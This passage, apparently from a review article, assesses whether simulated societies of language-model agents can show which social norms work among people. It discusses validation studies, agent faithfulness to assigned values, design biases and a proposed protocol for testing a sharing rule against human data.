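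Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, tested policies for reducing homelessness by simulating Barcelona with and without each policy. The simulation has 80 agents and covers two months. The agents follow rules, and the language model translates each policy into changes to those rules. The researchers simulated three situations in which GPT-4.1 and a local expert had recommended different policies, running each version ten times.

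They scored how well the city met homeless people's needs for physical wellbeing, safety, belonging and self-esteem, each on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1's choices did somewhat better overall. In the first situation, for example, belonging rose by 0.021 under its policy and fell by 0.036 under the expert's, while safety rose by about 0.03 under both. Several of the other differences were small enough to be due to chance.

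The more serious difficulty is that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, translated each policy into the simulation's rules. These rules are a table of how much each of 11 actions satisfies each of 14 needs, and DeepSeek-R1 edited the table after reading the policy. The figures in the table determine the final score, so a policy could do well because DeepSeek-R1 expected it to make people feel they belonged. The comparison is useful for seeing what follows from the model's expectations, but to check whether they are right, the researchers would need to set the figures from records of people who had lived under similar policies.

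### How few studies carry out the whole test

A full norm test would give the agents known values, vary the norm while keeping everything else the same, and score the outcome by a stated value. The factory community has the first of these, but Zhang and colleagues changed the residents' values and left the town's rules alone. The five studies above each cover a different part of the test:

| Study | Did the agents have assigned values? | Did the norm vary? | Did a value supply the score? |
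|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Partly: altruistic or selfish starting beliefs | Partly: voting on or off, with rules written by the agents | No: survival time and efficiency |
| Zhou and colleagues | Partly: traits such as altruism and empathy | Yes: four policies, then unequal treatment | Nearly: stated willingness to help |
| Kumar and colleagues | No | Yes: different constitutions | Partly: productivity, survival and conflict |
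| Liao and colleagues | Yes: moral types | No: the role models varied | Yes: beliefs about sharing and robbing |
| Le Coz and colleagues | No | Yes: with and without a policy | Partly: how far people's needs were met |

None of the five does all three in full, and none uses Schwartz's ten values. ProSim comes closest, but Zhou and colleagues didn't compare a mostly altruistic population with a mostly selfish one under the same policy. Researchers have published too few tests of norms in societies of language models with assigned values to say yet which kinds of norm do well in them.

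The missing experiment wouldn't be especially difficult. A researcher could create three populations for the factory community, one whose residents mostly value benevolence, one whose residents mostly value power, and one with a realistic mixture. Each population would be run 20 times with the sharing rule and 20 times without it, for a total of 120 runs. The main result would be the rule's effect in each population, measured separately by how many residents had enough to eat and by how much freedom they kept to use their own resources.

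Research on rule-based agents already provides much of the theory for such a test, and that research is still developing. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) sets out a plan for representing human values formally, aligning individual agents and whole systems with them, and explaining behaviour in terms of values.

### Seeking a balance between values and norms

The tests so far hold the agents' values fixed and compare norms to find which works best. In a lasting society, values and norms can change each other. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying the two together in systems where software agents act on behalf of people and organisations. Such a system is in equilibrium when its norms agree with its members' values, so that members can act on their values without breaking the rules.

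The resident who hides income is out of equilibrium because obeying the tax conflicts with its desire for power. Ajmeri and colleagues describe two ways to respond. The first is norm revision, in which the organisation changes its rules. For instance, it might publicly honour the largest taxpayers so that paying brings status. The second is value reflection, in which members reconsider their priorities or become aware of ones they hadn't noticed. If only the norms ever change, the organisation may end up revising them to suit every passing preference, or may need ever stricter rules to deal with the same conflict.

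Nobody yet has good measures of how far a society is from equilibrium. Counting how many members obey isn't enough, since people may obey out of conviction or fear. A simulation could help distinguish the two. If a researcher removed the penalty for breaking the sharing rule and residents kept sharing, fear of the penalty couldn't explain their behavior, though habit still could.

Ajmeri and colleagues also want to find two kinds of tipping point. The first is where a shift in members' values forces the norms to change, as when people abandon an organisation's rules after they stop believing it can keep them safe. The second is where a successful norm changes what people value. Norms that change too slowly become irrelevant, while norms or values that change too fast leave people unable to coordinate. If Mercuur and colleagues are right that values are more static than norms, most short-run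 adjustment will have to come from the norms.

The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. Simulated societies are an obvious place to try it out, but they make one of the two remedies, changing values, unrealistically easy. Changing a person's values takes years, if it is possible at all, whereas a researcher can rewrite an agent's profile in seconds. A simulation could reach equilibrium under almost any norm if the researcher let the agents' values adapt quickly enough.

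A society can also reach equilibrium with terrible results. The factory community has no rule against attacks, so a town full of power-seekers could all act on their values and obey every rule while the population died out. Ajmeri and colleagues would not count that as a success, since they want equilibrium to support behaviour that benefits others, and they accept that some disobedience can be good for a society. A test of their proposal would therefore have to measure survival as well as rule-breaking.

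## Can such a simulation show whether a norm would work among people?

The answer depends on how strong the claim is. If residents of the factory community go hungry less often under a sharing rule, a town council could use the simulation to look for gaps in the rule's wording or to forecast how many people the rule would feed, but the forecast needs far more evidence. The table lists four claims, from the easiest to support to the hardest.

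| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation exposes a loophole | Residents can leave spare units with a friend overnight | One run in which it happens, and a check that people could do the same |
| It suggests a hypothesis | The rule works better if residents can discuss it first | The same pattern across runs, models and wordings, then a study of people |
| It ranks norms correctly | The sharing rule feeds more people than a tax would | Agents whose errors don't favour either norm, and correct rankings of similar norms that people have tried |
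| It predicts the size of an effect | The rule cuts hunger by 15 percent | Precise human data on comparable effects, which the simulation matches better than a simple guess does |

A single run can expose a loophole even if the agents behave unlike real people, because a loophole depends on what the rule's wording permits, not on how often people would exploit it. But a hundred runs without cheating don't show that the rule has no loopholes, because a model trained to follow instructions may never try to get around it.

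Cross and Haber (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, show how a simulation can produce a hypothesis worth testing. They first looked for an agent design that reproduced the results of two well-known human studies of cooperation and punishment, then used it to simulate conditions those studies had not covered. Agents contributed more to a common pot when they could talk before each round, and an experiment could check whether people do too.

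*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and Sun, 2026) makes a related distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research. Some researchers try to make agents interchangeable with people through better prompts or more training. Others also collect some human answers and use them to correct the simulated ones statistically. Under explicit assumptions, this second approach gives valid estimates of an effect at a lower cost than a study with only human participants.

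### How unfaithful agents can reverse a ranking

A simulation can rank two norms in the wrong order if its agents don't act on their assigned values, even though ranking norms seems easier than predicting their effects. In an invented population, 70 percent of people hold value A and 30 percent hold value B. The table shows the share of each group that complies with each of two norms.

| | Norm 1 | Norm 2 |
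|---|---|---|
| A-holders | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B-holders | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Whole population | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Simulation in which 44% of A-agents act on A | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Among people, norm 1 wins, because 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. In the simulation, only 44 percent of the agents assigned A act on it, and the rest behave like B-holders. This reduces the share of the population acting on A from 70 percent to 31 percent, so norm 2 wins easily.

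The ranking of the two norms reverses when fewer than about 82 percent of the A-agents are faithful. In the conversation study, 44 percent of GPT-4o agents expressed their assigned values, though that study judged worldviews, not compliance. Norm 2 would still score higher, by 0.59 to 0.56, if the unfaithful agents complied half the time under both norms instead of behaving exactly like B-holders.

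More runs would make the researcher more confident in the wrong ranking, because repetition reduces random noise but every run contains the same unfaithful agents. With 25 agents and one run of each norm, chance would correctly put norm 1 ahead about 7 percent of the time. With 20 runs of each, that would almost never happen.

### Designs that produce their own results

Even a simulation with faithful agents can be misleading if the study's design pushes them towards a particular result. *The PIMMUR Principles* sets out six requirements and checks them in 576 simulations from 350 papers. The last column covers the small group of studies on norms, compliance and sanctions.

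| Principle | Requirement | All studies | Norm studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, thinking style or values | 85% | 91% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to totals that the researcher supplies | 93% | 75% |
| Memory | Agents carry what they have learned from one round to the next | 84% | 56% |
| Minimal control | The instructions don't push agents towards the expected result | 47% | 50% |
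| Unawareness | Agents can't work out what the experiment is about | 38% | 50% |
| Realism | The researcher compares results with data on people, not only with a theory | 36% | 8% |

About 91 percent of the simulations broke at least one principle, and only 14 met all six. There are only 13 norm studies, and some have missing information, so their percentages are rough. The 8 percent that met the realism requirement is apparently a single study. In a separate group of 27 studies on how norms, institutions and cultures emerge, 24 percent met the realism requirement.

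In the test of unawareness, the six models guessed each study's purpose from its instructions and were right 65 percent of the time overall. Older models in an earlier pilot were right 51 percent of the time. This suggests that the problem grows as models improve, though the pilot covered a different set of papers.

The scores for minimal control are less certain. Models made those judgements too, and they agreed only moderately with a human check (0.49 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement). The models often flagged personality traits that human experts considered a legitimate part of a profile, and they could make the same mistake with an assigned value.

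The auditors also reran five published simulations after changing the designs:

- In a study of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias because people do. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56 to 33 percent.
- In a study of friends and enemies, the original agents could read everyone's relationships in the prompt, and 61 percent of groups ended up "balanced", as a famous theory predicts. When agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, the figure was 34 percent.
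- In a game of telephone, the original agents had orders to pass on a message as accurately as possible. Without those orders, the message changed faster.
- Agents followed the crowd less when they had to learn its opinion from a discussion instead of reading a tally.
- When agents chose friends after talking to them, and not by looking at how many friends they had, friendships remained about as unequally distributed as before.

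Four of the five results therefore depended heavily on the design. That proportion may not hold for the whole field, because the auditors picked studies that broke either minimal control or unawareness. The reruns also compare one simulation with another, so we can't tell from them whether 34 or 61 percent is closer to the figure for human groups. Meeting the first five principles removes some known causes of error, but only the sixth requires a comparison with people.

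Some researchers now design their studies around similar requirements. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) gives varied agents limited memories and open-ended prompts, and calibrates one condition to population statistics. It sensibly never tells the agents that they are in an experiment, though a model may still infer this.

### Which questions need more variety?

In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should limit their claims according to how varied their agents are. They think language models tend to act as an "average persona" because training favors likely text over unusual responses. For example, in a game where players guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human answers but gave too few of the others.

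If the agents match people's average behaviour but vary too little, Wu and colleagues would accept qualitative conclusions about the group, such as a finding that sharing spreads. They would be wary of exact percentages and of stories about individual agents. If the average is wrong too, the simulation may be unusable.

They suggest asking whether the research question would still have an answer if every agent were replaced by the average person. For many norms, it wouldn't. Suppose ten residents each start sharing once enough others do. The first shares even if nobody else does, the second needs one other sharer, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. Once the first resident shares, the second does too, then the third, until everyone shares. Their average threshold is 4.5 other sharers. If ten simulated agents all had that threshold, none would start sharing, so the norm would fail in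 the simulation even though the average was exactly right.

Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 influential simulations. Fourteen compared their results with some human evidence. All 14 checked the average, and nine also checked the variety among agents, which most of those nine found to be too low. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions that depend heavily on differences between agents, but only four of these checked both the average and the variety. Eighteen of the 21 did keep their conclusions to broad patterns in the group. The sample is small and consists of prominent papers, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

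Group results can hide a lack of variety among agents. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to repeat a human study in which each of about 600 players chose every round whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a network. The researchers tried nine models, which produced very different levels of cooperation, and continued with Llama 4 because it came closest to the human data. As among people, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. But when the players were arranged in a regular grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.17 among people and 0.07 among agents. The agents also responded differently than people did to what their neighbours had just done.

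Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the group's fluctuations more like those of human groups in some versions, but it didn't correct how the remaining agents decided. A simulation repaired this way may still be a poor test of a norm, because random players don't respond to a new rule at all.

### Why lifelike agents are not enough

Researchers often check agents by asking whether their behaviour looks believable. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), human evaluators watched replays of the agents' two-day lives and gave good ratings for whether the agents' thoughts and conversations made sense. But an agent that talks believably about a norm might still respond quite unlike a person if the penalty for breaking it changed.

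Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, make this point and add that a society's outcomes depend not only on conversations but also on who sees what, who acts first, what agents give up to take each action, and who enforces the rules. Small choices in how a simulation sets these conditions can create a difference in results between two policies that the policies themselves did not cause.

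When a program puts a new rule in every agent's prompt, every agent knows the rule, but some people in a real town might never hear of it. Suppose 90 percent of people who know a complicated rule obey it, compared with 70 percent for a simple one. In the simulation, more agents obey the complicated rule. In the town, perhaps half the residents hear about the complicated rule and 80 percent hear about the simple one. If only those who know a rule follow it, compliance is 45 percent for the complicated rule and 56 percent for the simple one. The simulation would therefore rank the two rules wrongly even though every agent behaved realistically.

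Li and Tao therefore want researchers to specify the environment separately from the agents, including what agents know at the start, and to record how it changes. A researcher could then alter one part at a time and see whether the comparison between two norms gives the same result. Li and Tao consider the objection that this would bring back the rigid assumptions of older simulations, and reply that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and code, where they are harder to find.

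That reply is convincing, but an explicit assumption can still be wrong, as the table of actions and needs in the homelessness study may have been. Researchers have to check such assumptions against human data.

### Do agents need to reason as people do?

*Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how agents reach their decisions. An agent that shares food out of concern for others and one that shares because it fears a fine behave alike until the council abolishes the fine, so a simulation can match people's behavior under one norm and fail to match it under the next.

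Li and colleagues propose giving agents an explicit set of beliefs, with links showing which beliefs cause or support others. Researchers could then change an assumption, such as who controls a surveillance system, and trace how the agent's opinion changes. Li and colleagues also warn of an illusion of consensus. In their example, simulated renters, planners, and coastal and rural residents all agree on subsidised flood insurance. The agents speak of "equity" and "resilience" but don't mention displacement or lost income from land, which real residents might fight over.

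Li and colleagues don't ask for perfectly logical agents, only for agents that change their minds, or hold contradictory views, under the same conditions as people. This is their answer to the objection that people are inconsistent and often invent reasons after acting. To the objection that a large simulation has to simplify, they reply that simplification is acceptable unless it erases differences within a group without anyone having modelled them.

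Their proposal is mainly a framework, and a neat diagram of beliefs could be as unrealistic as a fluent speech. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) describes a more direct check, which keeps the situation fixed and tests whether simulated reasons lead to the same behaviour as human ones. Researchers can also vary the fine and compare how compliance changes in agents and in people, without relying on stated reasons.

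### Comparing a simulated forum with a real one

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) made an unusually careful comparison of a simulated society with a real one. They simulated a technology forum on Voat, a website similar to Reddit. They used ten 30-day samples of the forum's activity to set the number of users and their posting rate, then compared 30 simulated months with 30 other samples. The agents ran on an uncensored model because an ordinary chatbot might be too polite for the forum.

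| Average over 30 days | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Toxicity of opening posts (0 to 1) | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Core members, as a share of the main network | 19.6% | 5.1% |

The simulation matched the real forum's numbers of users and opening posts within the margin of error. Much of this match followed from the settings, because the researchers had taken the rates of joining, leaving and posting from the same forum's records. The topics also matched almost perfectly, partly because the agents discussed links taken from the forum. The simulation did worse on properties that the settings determined less directly. Its interactions were less concentrated around a small core of users than the real forum's, and it had fewer repeated exchanges. This may be partly because the agents had no memory of their own.

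The simulation's errors in toxicity would distort a test of a moderation rule. Simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones on Voat, while simulated comments were less toxic than real ones. Multiplying average toxicity by the number of posts and comments suggests that opening posts contained about a third of all toxicity in the simulation but only about 11 percent on Voat. A rule that screened opening posts would therefore look about three times as useful in the simulation as on Voat.

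Tomašević and colleagues didn't test such a rule, and they present the study as evidence about one small community. The study is still a good example for others because they repeated both sides of the comparison, kept separate data for calibration and validation, and reported where the simulation failed.

### When a match with people proves little

A norm test is about change, so the best validation compares the change that a norm produces in agents with the change it produces in people. Researchers usually choose a margin of acceptable error and count a match when:

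|simulated effect − human effect| + 1.645 × standard error of the difference < margin

The standard error expresses the uncertainty due to limited samples. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, noticed that someone who always predicts "no effect" can pass the same test. This happens whenever:

|human effect| + 1.645 × standard error of the human effect < margin

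Suppose a norm raises sharing among people by 0.10 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the effect gives 0.18. If the margin for a match is 0.20, a prediction of no effect counts as matching the human result, and anyone could make that prediction without running a simulation.

Shao and colleagues applied this check to GPT-4's predictions for an archive of 70 American survey experiments. GPT-4 matched the human result in 58 of 156 comparisons, but a prediction of "no effect" would also have matched in 42 of those 58. The other 16 are evidence that GPT-4 responds to what an experiment changes, because a model that ignored the change would have produced only one or two such matches.

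The archive also suggests that models predict the order of effects better than their size. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the human effects, but their errors were only slightly smaller than if it had predicted zero every time. Multiplying all the predictions by the same factor removed most of the error. This is some of the best evidence for using models to rank interventions, but it comes from people who answered surveys separately, not from societies in which people influence one another.

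Shao and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to reconstruct two experiments on social norms, which had told people how many of their compatriots supported action on climate change. Sonnet matched the human effect on three of the four planned measures of what people intended to do, but a prediction of no effect would have matched on all four. The information shifted people's beliefs about the norm by 0.351 standard deviations, but shifted the simulated people's beliefs by only 0.065. The researchers singled out this result after seeing the data, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, agents could seriously understate the effect of norms that work by changing what people think others believe.

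### Do the usual defences hold?

Wu and colleagues cite Anthis and colleagues (2025), who call these simulations a promising research method as long as researchers deal with problems such as bias and lack of diversity.

One defence of these simulations is that every model simplifies. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, simulated residents follow a simple rule about their neighbours, and divided neighbourhoods appear. Real people are more complicated, but the model shows how segregation can arise. This is a good defence of using simulations to suggest hypotheses. It is weaker when they are used to rank norms, because Schelling's readers can see what he left out, while a researcher using a language model often doesn't know which human traits are missing or whether they affect one norm more than another.

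Another reply is that comparing two norms cancels the model's bias, because if the same overly generous agents live under both, their generosity raises both scores equally. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses this kind of comparison, in which agents see either an ordinary social media feed or one of four modified versions.

The invented example shows when the argument fails. The same 39 percent of the population behaves like B-holders instead of A-holders under both norms, which changes each norm's score by:

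error = 0.39 × (B-holders' compliance − A-holders' compliance)

This lowers norm 1 by 0.24 and raises norm 2 by 0.04. The same bias in the agents affects the two norms differently, and the errors cancel only if the gap between the two groups' rates of obedience is the same under both norms. For example, a norm that A-holders obey at 0.8 and B-holders at 0.2 would always score 0.1 below norm 1, however unfaithful the agents were. Simulations may therefore be more useful for comparing two versions of a rule that appeal to the same people than for comparing rules that appeal to different people.

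The cooperation experiment allows a rough check of the same argument on real data. Players either kept the same neighbours or got new ones every round, and the table gives the average share of rounds in which they cooperated.

| Network | People, same neighbours | People, new neighbours | Agents, same neighbours | Agents, new neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has about four neighbours | 37% | 29% | 29% | 24% |
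| Some have many more than others | 41% | 32% | 31% | 36% |

In the even network, the agents cooperated less than people did in both versions, but the comparison between versions matched the human result. In the uneven network, keeping the same neighbours raised cooperation among people and lowered it among agents. The simulated figures seem to come from one run of each version, so this reversal may be due to chance. Still, nobody could have predicted from the even network that the bias would no longer cancel out in the uneven one. *SocioVerse2* (2026), which describes a large simulation system, acknowledges that such comparisons hold only under the model's own assumptions and that claims about real effects need outside evidence.

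Defenders also point out that older, rule-based simulations often lack validation, though some researchers have validated theirs, as Mercuur and colleagues did with the ultimatum game. But gaps in the evidence for older simulations don't show that language-model simulations are accurate. Defenders have a more persuasive practical argument, which is that a council has to choose a rule anyway, and a flawed simulation might still be better than a guess. Researchers can test this by comparing the simulation's predictions with experts' forecasts of the same results.

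### A validation protocol for the sharing rule

To test the sharing rule on people, researchers could turn the factory community into a game. Groups of ten would earn tokens worth real money and pay one token a round to stay in. One version would have no rule. Another would have the sharing rule, applied to tokens. In a third, everyone would pay a small fee into a common fund for players about to drop out. The validation could then go as follows:

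1. Write down the claim first. For instance, the sharing rule keeps more players in the game than the fund does. Fix the smallest difference that would matter and the number of runs.
2. Collect the human data. Every participant takes the PVQ and plays one version. By Shao and colleagues' formula, testing agreement to within 0.20 standard deviations takes at least 136 independent people per version. Players in a group affect one another, so 30 groups of ten would be safer. Use only the games without a rule to adjust the simulation, and have someone outside the team lock away the other results.
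3. Build an agent for each participant and check its expressed values. A good PVQ score may show only that the model understands the words, so include open conversations and small choices with tokens. Report the results for each value separately, along with how varied the agents are, and check again at the end of the game.
4. Announce the rule inside the game and record which agents have heard of it. Ask fresh copies of the model what the experiment is testing. If most can tell, redesign the instructions.
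5. Vary what shouldn't matter. With three models from different developers, five wordings of the profiles and the rule, and 20 runs of each version, there would be 900 games. Change the order in which agents act as well. Add a dummy rule, such as one that makes players name their factory. If it keeps as many players in the game as the sharing rule does, the simulation is responding to the mere presence of a rule.
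6. Find out how much unfaithfulness the ranking can survive. Replace a growing share of the agents with ones that ignore their profiles, and note when the order flips. If the agents' measured faithfulness is near that point, don't report a ranking.
7. Publish the predictions, then unlock the human data. Compare the order of the rules, the size of their effects, the differences between players and the compliance of people with different values. See whether the simulation did better than "no effect" and than experts' forecasts.

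If the models produce different orders, the researchers can still report any loopholes and treat the rest as hypotheses. If they all produce the correct order, the result is encouraging but weak evidence, since a coin toss would order two rules correctly half the time. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with other pairs of norms, because the chance of ordering five pairs correctly by luck is only 1 in 32. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a platform that reconstructs published human experiments and runs them on agents, could make this easier, though the published results may already be in a model's training data.

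By the end, the researchers would no longer need a simulation to learn how these two rules work in this game, but they could use it for rules that nobody has played yet. They would then have to judge how closely those rules and the people living under them resemble the ones they had tested.
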